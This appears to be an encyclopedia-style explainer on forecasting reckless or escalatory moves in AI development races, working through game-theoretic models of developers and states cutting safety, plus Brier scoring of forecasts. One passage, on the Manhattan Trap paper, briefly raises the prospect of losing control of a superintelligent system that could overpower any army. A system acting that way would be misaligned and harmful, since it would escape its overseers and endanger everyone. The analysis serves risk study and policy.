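# Predicting reckless or escalatory moves by rivals in AI development races

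## What counts as a reckless or escalatory move, and what does it mean to predict one?

An AI development race is a contest in which companies or states try to build more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. The leading companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers because they train models at or near the highest current capability. Among states, the contest is mainly between the United States and China. Each competitor decides how fast to go and how much safety work to do based partly on a guess about what the others will do. A company has a reason to cut its own testing short if it expects a competitor to launch next month, and a government may consider sabotage if it expects an adversary to reach some decisive capability first. Forecasters try to replace these guesses with predictions based on incentives, by writing down what each side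 wants and working out what it would then do.

### Reckless moves and escalatory moves

A move is reckless if it carries a risk of serious harm that the actor would not accept without a rival to beat. Suppose a developer would normally spend eight weeks testing whether a new model can help people build weapons, but cuts this to two because a competitor has announced a launch date. The cut is reckless if the developer would have considered the risk too great without that competitor.

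Under the better-known definition from criminal law, in the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk. The Illinois General Assembly's *720 ILCS 5/4-6* uses the same words and adds that the disregard must depart grossly from the care a reasonable person would take. The word "unjustifiable" makes this definition hard to apply to a race. According to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, a person who takes a substantial risk for a proper purpose, as a surgeon may, is not reckless. Any company in a race can claim a proper purpose, such as keeping a less careful rival from getting there first, and an outsider would have to judge that claim before calling a move reckless.

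Asking what the actor would do without a rival avoids the argument, but it misses some dangerous actors. One that is careless by temperament, or that sincerely thinks the danger is small, would take the risk anyway and so does not count as reckless. The question is also hard to answer, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the rival. The best evidence is usually the actor's own earlier standard, but even that can mislead, since tests may get shorter because they have improved.

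An escalatory move raises the speed, stakes or hostility of a contest and invites a stronger response. The idea comes from military strategy. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), by Morgan, Mueller and colleagues at the American policy research organisation RAND, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. *Back to the Brink*, a study of crisis management from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, likewise treats the threshold as dependent on another state's perception.

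Whether a move counts as escalation depends on who observes it and how they interpret it. During NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb Army, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one air-defence target for purely practical reasons, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw their use as a major escalation. This fits what the RAND monograph calls inadvertent escalation, where one side acts on purpose without seeing how the other will read it. Deliberate escalation is meant to gain an advantage or send a signal, while accidental escalation happens when someone bombs the wrong target or strays over a border. The monograph excludes arms races from its analysis because they usually give states ample time to decide, so its terms need some care when applied to a contest over data centres and research budgets.

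A move can be reckless without being escalatory, or the reverse. A company that secretly releases an untested model to a few customers is reckless, but rivals can't react until they find out, at which point the release may well escalate the race. A government that announces a doubling of its AI spending may prompt a matching programme abroad without taking any risk it would have refused without a rival. A rushed, heavily publicised launch is both reckless and escalatory. The distinction matters to forecasters because reckless moves are often hidden, so nobody may ever learn whether the forecast came true.

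A company's reckless or escalatory moves are mostly departures from its own safety practice. A developer can shorten its pre-release tests, release a model early with known faults unfixed, or weaken a pledge, for example by rewriting a published promise to stop training when safeguards fall behind. It can also train under weak security, which lets thieves copy the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and pass them to somebody less careful. The most visible form of restraint is a pause, which is a deliberate stop or delay in training, internal use or release.

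States can make more aggressive moves. A government can start a crash programme, putting money, chips and staff into one project to meet a deadline. It can also steal a rival's weights or research, sabotage its computers or power supply, or attack its data centres. Sabotage or force is a preventive attack when the aim is to stop the rival from gaining a future advantage. Theft may carry little risk of an accident for the thief but may still provoke a furious response once the victim discovers it.

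### Payoffs, and the games they make

Formal models usually reduce all of these moves to two options, which we can call "hold back" and "race." *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives each of two countries a choice between "baseline" and "accelerated" development and leaves out the tactics of individual firms. A payoff is a number for how much an actor values an outcome, counting all its consequences, including money, prestige, the chance of disaster, and any scruple the actor has about harming others. Each cell in the table below gives the actor's payoff and then its rival's, using invented numbers.

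| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Actor races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the rival holds back, the actor gets 4 by holding back too and 5 by racing. If the rival races, the actor gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. An actor's best response is the choice with the highest expected payoff given what the others do, so racing is the best response in both cases. The rival's payoffs mirror the actor's, so the rival races as well. Both racing is the only equilibrium in the table, meaning the only outcome in which each actor's choice is a best response to the other's. It gives each side 2, while mutual restraint would have given each 4.

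A game with this shape is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing (defecting) whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that each player only has to know its own payoffs to reach this conclusion, and need not form any view of the other's. This supports a confident forecast that both will race, however much they reassure each other.

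If racing alone is worth 3 instead of 5, perhaps because each side now thinks a rushed system would hurt its own makers, the best response to a rival that holds back is to hold back too (4 beats 3). The best response to a rival that races is still to race (2 beats 0). This is a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best by matching the other's choice. The name comes from Rousseau's story of two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can desert the other and catch a hare alone.

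A stag hunt has two equilibria, and the payoffs alone do not determine which one occurs, so a forecaster needs to know what the actor believes. Suppose the actor thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so holding back is better only when *p* is above two thirds. An actor that is 60% confident its rival will hold back will race, even though it would prefer that both hold back and its rival may feel the same. The useful evidence in a stag hunt is therefore what the two sides think of each other, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it is what they want. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, which of these two patterns appears depends on whether the expected gain from accelerating outweighs the shared harm from a riskier technology.

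In the game of Chicken, mutual racing is the worst outcome for both sides, as it would be if the bottom right of the original table were −1, −1. Each side's best response is then the opposite of the other's move, so theory predicts that one side races and the other gives way, but it does not determine which one.

It is hard to know which game two real rivals are playing. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how language models behave in dangerous strategic situations, links capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt, and brinkmanship to chicken. But when the researchers had a language model, GPT-5.1, match a catalogue of AI risks to six standard games, it classified 604 of the risks as strategic and assigned each of those to three games on average, partly because its instructions told it to be inclusive. The researchers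 then had scenarios written to fit one game each. Two people read 30 of these without seeing any numbers and agreed on the game in 26. People seem to recognise a game easily once a text spells out how each side ranks the outcomes, but rival companies do not publish their rankings.

If a payoff includes every consequence an actor cares about, an analyst can find payoffs that explain any action after the fact, usually without meaning to cheat. The remedy is to write the payoffs down beforehand. In *Escalation Space and Assumptions about Enemy Motivations*, Jones (1980) similarly advised military warning analysts to state their assumptions about how the enemy decides, since they cannot avoid making some. The table also omits the case where the actor has no rival, and whether racing is reckless depends on what the actor would do in that case.

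### Three things a forecast may claim

The weakest claim is about the direction of pressure, such as "A competitor is catching up, so this developer is more likely to shorten its tests than it was last year." Analyzing payoffs is a good way to arrive at such a claim. It can be true even if the tests stay the same length, because something else, such as a regulator, may push the other way. A single case can therefore hardly refute it, and checking it requires comparing many cases in which the pressure differed.

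A dated forecast gives the probability that a specific act will happen by a deadline, such as a 20% chance that by 31 December the developer will release its next model before completing the tests it has promised. The 2-by-2 table does not yield this probability. The forecast must also describe the act precisely enough for strangers to agree afterwards on whether it happened, so "cuts corners on safety" is too vague.

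Decision-makers often also want a conditional forecast of what the rival would do if their own side acted first. The answer depends heavily on the game. Suppose one side visibly holds back first. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the rival then races, because it gets 5 from racing and 4 from holding back. In the stag hunt, it gets 4 from holding back and 3 from racing, so it holds back too. A unilateral pause that the rival can see and believe in therefore brings about the outcome both sides wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the more pessimistic case in David Hume, whose two grain farmers both lose their harvests because neither trusts the other to return a day's labour.

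Forecasters can easily mistake correlation for causation when they make conditional forecasts. Suppose two companies tend to shorten their tests in the same months. One company's restraint is then decent evidence that the other is also holding back, but it may not cause the other's restraint, since both may be reacting to the same investors or the same new chips. Philosophers argue over an extreme version, also discussed in the encyclopedia, in which the two players in a prisoner's dilemma are exact replicas who always make the same choice even though neither affects the other. A government considering a pause needs to know what the pause would cause its rivals to do, and past correlations may not show that.

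History is little direct help either, because we see only what followed the choices that were actually made. According to the RAND monograph, American analysts could not predict with certainty how their own government would react to the deliberate destruction of its satellites. In many such cases the leaders themselves would not know until they faced the event. Better intelligence about a rival will not reveal a reaction that nobody there has decided on yet.

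### Scoring a probability

Probability forecasts should be scored over many cases, because an event given a 20% chance can happen without the forecast being wrong. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the usual measure, the Brier score. In its common form, this is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave a launch a probability of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Scores are averaged over many forecasts, and lower is better. Brier's original formula also adds the squared difference for the probability that the event will not happen, which doubles every score for a yes-or-no event.

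Because the score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 0.7 and says 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 1 to sound decisive raises it to 0.30.

A forecaster's score means little until one compares it with the score from always forecasting the base rate, which is how often the event has occurred in comparable past cases. Brier worked through ten actual rain forecasts, and it rained on three of those occasions. A forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another could do no better than to say 0.3 every time, which scores (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) ÷ 10 = 0.21. The real forecaster scored about 0.095 on the same scale, less than half of that, so they evidently knew something about the individual occasions. This is a demanding comparison, because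 the forecaster did not know in advance that it would rain three times in ten.

Predicting rivals' moves is harder than predicting rain because the forecaster has to choose which past cases are comparable. HCSS reports more than 450 international crises since the end of the First World War, 45% of them without any violence, so the base rate for at least some violence is 55%. Forecasting 55% for every crisis in that record would give a Brier score of 0.2475, barely better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time. The base rate also covers only crises between states, so it can't be used to estimate how often companies shorten their tests.

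Rare events cause the opposite problem, because a poor forecast can score well. Suppose preventive attacks had occurred in 2 of 100 comparable cases. A forecaster who said "never" every time would get a seemingly excellent score of 0.02 despite missing both attacks. Saying 2% every time would have scored 0.0196, only slightly better.

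## When do the payoffs of a race predict that rivals will cut safety?

There have been too few AI races to provide a base rate, so forecasters often start from a formal model. The two-by-two games allow only holding back or racing, but a developer usually has to decide how much safety work to do before a release. That decision depends on factors outsiders might hope to measure, such as the developer's lead and how bad it would consider a rival's victory. Several models use these factors to make predictions. In all of them, competition can make a cautious actor reckless, but their results conflict on whether a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one and whether extra competitors increase the danger.

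### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's *s*, which is the probability that its AI works safely rather than causing a disaster.

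Every team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much less it values a rival's safe success than its own. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. A team with no rivals would choose *s* = 1, since it would win anyway and gain nothing by taking risks. Any lower level of safety is therefore reckless, because a team would choose it only to compete.

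Now suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities and that the front-runner leads the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its AI then works with a probability of about *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it concedes instead, it gets 1 − *e* whenever the leader's AI works, or (1 − *e*)*s* on average. Undercutting pays if

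*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at 1. Taking more precautions would let the second team overtake it, and taking fewer would add risk for no benefit. The results for a lead of 0.2 are as follows:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Second team's payoff if it concedes | Second team's payoff if it undercuts |
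|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The last two columns match because the leader takes as many precautions as it can without making it worthwhile for the second team to overtake. With the same lead, the chance of disaster is 80% between bitter enemies and zero between mild competitors, so a forecaster using the formula needs to measure the enmity between the teams as well as the lead.

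The lead is also measured in units of safety, which are awkward to use. A lead of 0.2 means that the second team would have to give up 0.2 of safety to draw level. Outsiders would struggle to convert a lead of four months, for example, into these units, because they seldom know how much time a developer saves by skipping its tests or how much danger that adds.

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when more teams join. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With enmity at 1, their formula gives a two in three chance of disaster for two teams and five in six for five teams. With enmity at 0.5, the chance rises from 42% to 67%. More teams crowd the top of the field, which cuts the expected lead from a third to a sixth. Once the lead is known, though, the third team and those below it make no difference, so a forecaster who has already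 measured the lead shouldn't add a further penalty for a crowded field. (If teams cannot see each other's capabilities, extra teams sometimes lower the risk.)

The formula looks least believable near a tie. With no lead at all, it gives *s* = 0 for any positive enmity, however slight, so two evenly matched and almost friendly teams would be certain to cause a disaster. This happens because the highest score always wins, so a team can take the whole prize by being slightly less careful than its rival. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might get there gradually, each reducing its precautions a little in response to the others. Real contests also depend on luck, which weakens the incentive to make these small cuts. The prediction that a smaller lead means less safety is more credible than the 100% chance of disaster.

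### Near and distant prizes

In Armstrong's model, the race is over in one move, so developers can't respond to what their rivals did earlier. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses a model because data on the real race were hard to get, and it spreads the race over many rounds. In each round, a developer plays either safe or unsafe. Only safe play has a cost, and unsafe play is faster by a factor *k*. If *k* is 1.5, a developer that would need 150 rounds to finish safely needs only 100 when playing unsafe. Developers earn money from sales in every round, and the first to finish wins a much larger prize.

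Unsafe play carries a private risk *r*, the chance that a developer that always cuts corners suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. A developer that plays unsafe may also get caught in any round and lose that round's sales. In the model, some developers always play safe, some never do, and conditional developers start safe and then copy their opponent's last move. The researchers simulated a population of 100 developers that tend to imitate whoever is earning more, rather than assuming that developers calculate best responses, and looked at which behaviour took over.

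If the prize is near, it far outweighs the other payoffs. In one example the prize is 10,000 and takes 100 rounds to reach, which comes to 100 per round, compared with total sales of 4. Two developers share the prize whether both are safe or both are unsafe, but the unsafe pair gets it *k* times faster and keeps it with probability 1 − *r*. Both therefore do better playing safe if *k*(1 − *r*) is less than 1, or equivalently if *r* is above 1 − 1/*k*.

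Unsafe play can spread even when this condition holds, because an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize. In an evenly mixed population, an unsafe developer takes the whole prize against half of its opponents and splits it evenly with the other half, so before allowing for speed and risk it earns three times as much as a safe developer. It therefore earns more overall if 3*k*(1 − *r*) is greater than 1, which is the same as *r* being below 1 − 1/(3*k*).

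With *k* = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the private risk is below 33%, developers cut corners and all earn more by doing so. Between 33% and 78%, they still cut corners, although they would all earn more by playing safe. Above 78%, safe play takes over without regulation. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only up to a private risk of about 67%. Above that it is a stag hunt, but unsafe play still spreads until the risk reaches 78% because it has the higher expected payoff against a mix of safe and unsafe developers. Conditional developers don't help when the prize is near, since an unsafe opponent has already gained a decisive head start by the time they respond.

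More competitors make this worse. With five developers, the lower threshold stays at 33% but the upper one rises from 78% to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one developer who cuts corners and wins.

When the prize is distant, developers care mainly about current sales, the cost of safety and the chance of getting caught. If the same prize of 10,000 takes a million rounds to reach, it is worth only 0.01 per round. In the paper's example, sales bring in 4 per round and safety costs 1. Without monitoring, developers who always play safe outcompete unsafe ones if the private risk is above 64%. If each unsafe round has a 50% chance of exposure, safe developers outcompete unsafe ones even with no private risk.

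Conditional developers seem to do better still, holding out against unsafe ones once the private risk passes 25%. That threshold is probably too low, because the payoff table assigns conditional developers no private risk even after they have switched to unsafe play. Including that risk would raise the threshold to 50%. This is still well below the 78% for a near prize, so it doesn't change the main result that developers who believe the finish line is close are more likely to cut corners than those who expect to compete for decades.

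Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in a long race, since all the developers might earn more by cutting corners. Their measure of welfare counts only the developers' payoffs and leaves out harm to customers and bystanders. This makes the conclusion weak as policy advice, but it doesn't affect the model's use for prediction, because the developers' payoffs drive their behaviour.

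In another version of the model, a setback also harmed the unsafe developer's safe opponent. This made no difference when the prize was near, because a safe developer that is losing the race has almost nothing left to lose. When the prize was distant and the harm was fully shared, the private risk needed for safe play to win was 74%, up from 64%, because cutting corners is more attractive when it also hurts careful competitors.

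### When the laggard gambles and when it waits

Developers can sometimes reduce the danger by waiting until they understand the technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked as preliminary, includes this option in a model of a race between two states. Each state starts with some level of knowledge and has a fixed chance of learning more in every period. It can deploy the most powerful version its knowledge allows, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. More powerful versions are more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both sides. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely and is certain to win if it does.

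The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. Enmity, *e*, again lies between 0 and 1, so each state would prefer losing to a shared disaster. Where the model has several equilibria, the results are for the one with the lowest risk, so they are a best case.

In Armstrong's formula a smaller lead always means more danger, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed* the effect depends on the laggard. If enmity is moderate, or if the laggard is too weak to have much chance of winning, it doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up, so the race is safest while one side is clearly ahead. A capable laggard that hates its rival cuts corners on safety to stay in contention, because waiting probably means losing and it sees losing as nearly as bad as a disaster. Its gamble may push the leader into taking more risk as well. If this laggard catches up, it has less reason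 to gamble and the shared risk falls.

A forecaster who sees a gap widening should therefore find out what losing would mean to the side that is behind. A company that can live comfortably in second place will probably slow down, while a government that expects to be dominated may do the opposite. (People who fell behind in an experimental race did choose the unsafe option more often, according to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).)

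Safety research that makes the most powerful version of a technology less dangerous may lead states to use it when they would otherwise have waited. Stafford and colleagues illustrate this with a race in which one state is ahead and enmity is 0.3. If each use of the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, neither state deploys anything while one is ahead, and both use only the weaker version if the other catches up. If the risk is below about 17%, both immediately deploy the most powerful version they have.

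Suppose that safety research cuts the risk per attempt from 21% to 16%. Solving the game with the paper's other settings shows that the chance of the race ending in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%. Further safety improvements then reduce that chance, because both states are already using the most dangerous version and can't respond by choosing a riskier one. Bitter enemies reach this point sooner, so safety research is more likely to reduce the overall risk between them than between moderate rivals.

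This reversal occurs only when the technology is just dangerous enough to hold both sides back, and a safety improvement is large enough to change their minds but too small to make deployment safe. Still, it gives forecasters a reason not to assume that every safety breakthrough will make a race safer.

### The most eager competitor

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) again lets luck affect who wins. Each player decides how loosely to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone, so the danger depends on the loosest restrictions anyone chooses. If there is no catastrophe, a player with stronger technology is more likely to win, and a parameter α sets how much strength matters. When α is close to 0, all players have nearly the same chance of winning, and when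 it is very large, the strongest almost always wins.

In this model, all players end up equally lax about safety. A player who is stricter than the most lax rival can relax a little without adding to the danger, because that rival's choice already determines it, and relaxing improves the player's chance of winning. This applies even to a player who cares very little about winning. How much restraint the group can sustain depends only on the player most eager to win, because that player is the first to cut safety. A forecaster should therefore study the most reckless serious competitor much more closely than the average one.

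Eagerness is the value *w* that a player puts on winning, on a scale where a catastrophe costs 1. A player with *w* = 0.1 would accept one extra percentage point of catastrophe risk for ten extra points of winning chance. If the risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen, Polborn shows that the chance of catastrophe with *N* players is

1 ÷ [1 + *N*²/(*N* − 1) × (1 + *w*/*N*)/(α*w*)],

where *w* belongs to the most eager player. For two players with *w* = 0.1 and α = 3, this is 6.7%. If strength is much more decisive, with α = 30, it is 42%. Players who fear catastrophe ten times as much as they value winning would thus run a risk of more than two in five, because a small advantage almost decides the contest.

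The risk is highest with two players and falls as more join, though a single developer with no competitor would be safer still. Five players run a 4.5% risk when α is 3 and a 32% risk when α is 30. With five players, loosening restrictions a little is less likely to decide the winner than with two, while a catastrophe is about as bad for the player either way.

This seems to contradict both earlier findings about extra competitors. In Armstrong's model, newcomers raise the risk by shrinking the lead, but Polborn's players all start level, so there is no lead to shrink. Polborn also holds the eagerness of the most eager player fixed. A new entrant might be more eager than anyone already in the race, and this becomes more likely as more enter. The newcomer's eagerness matters more than the number of players. If a third player with *w* = 0.2 joins the two players above, the risk rises from 6.7%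 to 11%, whereas a third player no more eager than the others would lower it to 6.1%.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues as showing that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. The number of rivals is probably the least useful single statistic to collect, because its effect depends heavily on what else changes when a company enters or leaves.

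Polborn's percentages are also minimums. If one player drops every restriction, the others can't reduce the danger by keeping theirs, so they may as well drop them too. This means it is always an equilibrium for everyone to be completely reckless. As in a stag hunt, payoffs alone don't determine whether the players end up in that equilibrium or at the safest level they could sustain.

### Does a shared catastrophe deter anyone?

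One might expect a large enough danger to stop any race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may have no effect at all if the harm falls equally on everyone. In his model two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. Whoever deploys first pays a cost *I*. With probability *s* the system works safely and is worth *V*, of which the other state receives a share *f*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state *D*. The payoffs are

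deploying first: (1 − *f*)*sV* − (1 − *s*)*D* − *I*

following: *fsV* − (1 − *s*)*D*.

The catastrophe term, (1 − *s*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. If the winner takes everything (*f* = 0), the state deploys whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*s*, however large *D* is.

Suppose the AGI is worth 25 and costs 10 to deploy, with an 80% chance that it is safe, and that a catastrophe is worth −100 to each state. Deploying first is worth 20 − 20 − 10 = −10, while following is worth −20, so deploying first is better by 10. If a catastrophe is worth −1,000 instead, the payoffs are −190 and −200, and the difference is still 10. Both states would prefer that nobody deployed, which is worth 0 to each.

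Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region." Here it starts at *V* = 12.5, where deploying first becomes better than following. It ends at *V* = 37.5, where deploying would be worthwhile even without a rival. A state that deploys inside this range is reckless in the exact sense, since it would refuse the risk if it were alone. A worse catastrophe makes the range wider. At a cost of 1,000 it stretches from 12.5 to 262.5. (Tan's proposition about this writes the gap the wrong way round, but the conclusion stands.)

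The size of the catastrophe cancels, but its probability still matters, because a state whose system fails wins no prize. If the chance of safe deployment falls from 80% to 50%, the smallest prize for which the state will deploy rises from 12.5 to 20. An accident that makes AI look less controllable could therefore slow this race a little, contrary to Tan's prediction that such "warning shots" would change nothing unless they altered the payoffs in some other way.

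Tan contrasts the AI race with nuclear deterrence. The two cases differ only in what a state expects to happen if it waits. A state considering a nuclear first strike can choose not to attack, and if both sides can retaliate, peace continues, so waiting is worth 0. The loss from a nuclear catastrophe then counts only against striking, so it no longer cancels out, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. With the numbers above, a state would need a prize of 37.5 to strike first if the loss from catastrophe is 100, and 262.5 if it is 1,000. These prizes are the upper ends of the suicide region.

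For AGI, Tan assumes that waiting does not lower the chance of catastrophe, because the rival will deploy anyway with the same risk. This sits uneasily with another part of his model, in which systems become safer as researchers spend longer on them. If a state's restraint buys even a little time, or makes its rival slightly less hurried, then following is less dangerous than deploying now. Let *h* be the amount by which waiting reduces the chance of catastrophe. With *f* = 0, the advantage of deploying first becomes

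*sV* − *I* − *hD*.

The size of the catastrophe, *D*, matters whenever waiting reduces the risk. In the example, *sV* − *I* is 10. If waiting cuts the risk from 20% to 15%, the reduction *h* is 0.05 and the state holds back once *D* is above 200. If there is a 10% chance that the rival won't deploy, waiting cuts the risk from 20% to 18%, and the state holds back once *D* is above 500. Even a tiny reduction makes the state hold back if the catastrophe is bad enough, so the claim that size never matters holds only when *h* is exactly zero.

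*h* can also be negative. If a state thinks its rival is careless and would run a 25% risk, waiting makes a catastrophe more likely and *h* is −0.05. A larger *D* then gives the state more reason to deploy first. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium." The people most worried about a catastrophe may therefore race hardest, provided they trust themselves more than their competitors.

Tan defends his assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, so a state should take its rival's acceleration as given. In Abraham and colleagues' model, by contrast, the countries choose whether to start accelerating. Tan may be right about a race's last few weeks, when a rival has a finished system and is about to release it, but his assumption is much harder to believe years earlier, when each side is still reacting to the other. Models in which restraint can be beneficial, such as *Cooperating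 against Catastrophe* (2026) and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), can lead to far more hopeful conclusions.

Forecasters therefore most need evidence of what decision-makers believe would happen if they waited. Leaders who say a competitor will build the same thing regardless are describing *h* = 0, and those who say a competitor would build it more dangerously are describing a negative *h*. These statements are also convenient excuses, so they are weak evidence of belief unless the speaker has sacrificed something by acting on them.

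Tan's prediction would change if the states shared the prize or if unsafe deployment were penalized. If the follower kept 40% of the AGI's value, a state would need a prize of 62.5 before deploying, compared with 12.5 when the winner takes all. A penalty that falls only on whoever deploys an unsafe system has a similar effect, because it lowers the payoff from deploying but not from holding back. To align each state's decision with their joint interest, the penalty would have to be twice the loss each would suffer in a catastrophe. Tan admits nobody could pay that much, but smaller penalties would still help.

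### What to measure

The table shows how predicted recklessness or risk changes as each quantity increases. "Fixed" means the model holds the quantity constant or leaves it out.

| Quantity | Armstrong and colleagues | Han and colleagues | Stafford and colleagues | Polborn | Tan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | Falls | Fixed | Falls if enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak; rises if the laggard is capable and hostile | Fixed | Fixed |
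| Enmity | Rises | Fixed | Rises or stays the same | Rises with the most eager player's desire to win | Fixed, but distrust of a rival's safety raises it |
| Number of rivals | Rises, because the lead shrinks | Rises | Fixed at two | Falls beyond two players, if the newcomers are no more eager | Fixed at two |
| Prize for winning | Fixed | Rises, especially if the prize is near | Fixed | Rises, especially if small advantages are decisive | Rises; sharing the prize lowers it |
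| Share of the harm that falls on the reckless actor alone | Fixed | Falls if the prize is distant; no change if it is near | Fixed | Fixed | Falls |

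## When do incentives predict restraint instead?

Tan's prediction that states will deploy AGI depends on each state assuming its rival will deploy. In his example, deploying first is worth −10, following is worth −20 and nobody deploying is worth 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, waiting has an expected value of −20(1 − *p*), which is better than −10 when *p* is above one half. So the same payoffs can support a forecast of racing or of restraint.

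### How much trust restraint needs

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks) is a stag hunt, or trust dilemma. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions behind the case for racing. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent. The second is that states understand this and care most about their own survival.

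They then argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous even for the likely winner. A rival that learns of the project has a reason to attack it before it is finished. Rivals who didn't grasp the stakes wouldn't attack, but they wouldn't be racing either, so there would be no race to win. Hiding such a large project probably wouldn't work. Rivals who expected to win might not attack, but the race would then be too close to allow time for safety work.

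If the project survives, its makers may lose control of a system that can overpower any army. A decisive advantage probably requires very sudden progress, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Sudden progress leaves little time to develop methods of control. Even a controllable system would give the few people in charge of it the means to take over their own country.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting game with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. Holding back is then better when *p*, the probability that the rival holds back, is above one ninth. A state that sees only a 12% chance of its rival holding back would therefore hold back too, and an agreement could work even with very imperfect inspections.

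In another example from the same paper, restraint requires far more trust. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it instead, and it considers being at China's mercy as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, and would hold back only if it were at least 90% confident that China would do the same.

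The example leaves out war and a domestic takeover. If these raised the total danger of building from 10% to 50%, 50% confidence would be enough. How much trust leaders need therefore depends on how dangerous they think winning would be.

A similar question divides the two games in the model by Abraham and colleagues. The first country to develop AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. Acceleration by either country imposes a cost *c* on both. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

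(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a stag hunt if *c* is larger. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. The left side is then 16, so the countries race if the shared cost is 10, while a cost of 20 allows either mutual racing or mutual restraint.

Mutual racing remains an equilibrium however large *c* becomes, because the model makes the odd assumption that once one country accelerates, both incur *c* even if the slower country finishes first with a carefully built system. If both instead incurred *c* only when an accelerated system came first, holding back against a racing rival would cut the chance of incurring it from 100% to 70%. With the same numbers, racing would be the only equilibrium when *c* is below about 23, and both equilibria would exist between 23 and 53. Above 53, restraint would be the only equilibrium, so a forecaster could predict it without knowing what either country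 believed.

### When a pause serves the state that makes it

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026), a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, also contains a range of parameter values in which self-interest alone leads to restraint. Two states, a front-runner and a laggard, each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing at *W* = 1. Both states lose *C* in a catastrophe. If a racing state wins, catastrophe follows with probability *q*, which the researchers set at 15% after looking at surveys of AI experts. Racing multiplies a state's odds of winning by *k*.

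Let *L* be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. If its rival pauses, pausing is the best response when

*C* ≥ *WL*(1 − 1/*k*)/*q* − 1.

If its rival races, pausing is the best response when

*C* ≥ (1 − *q*)*WL*(*k* − 1)/*q* − 1.

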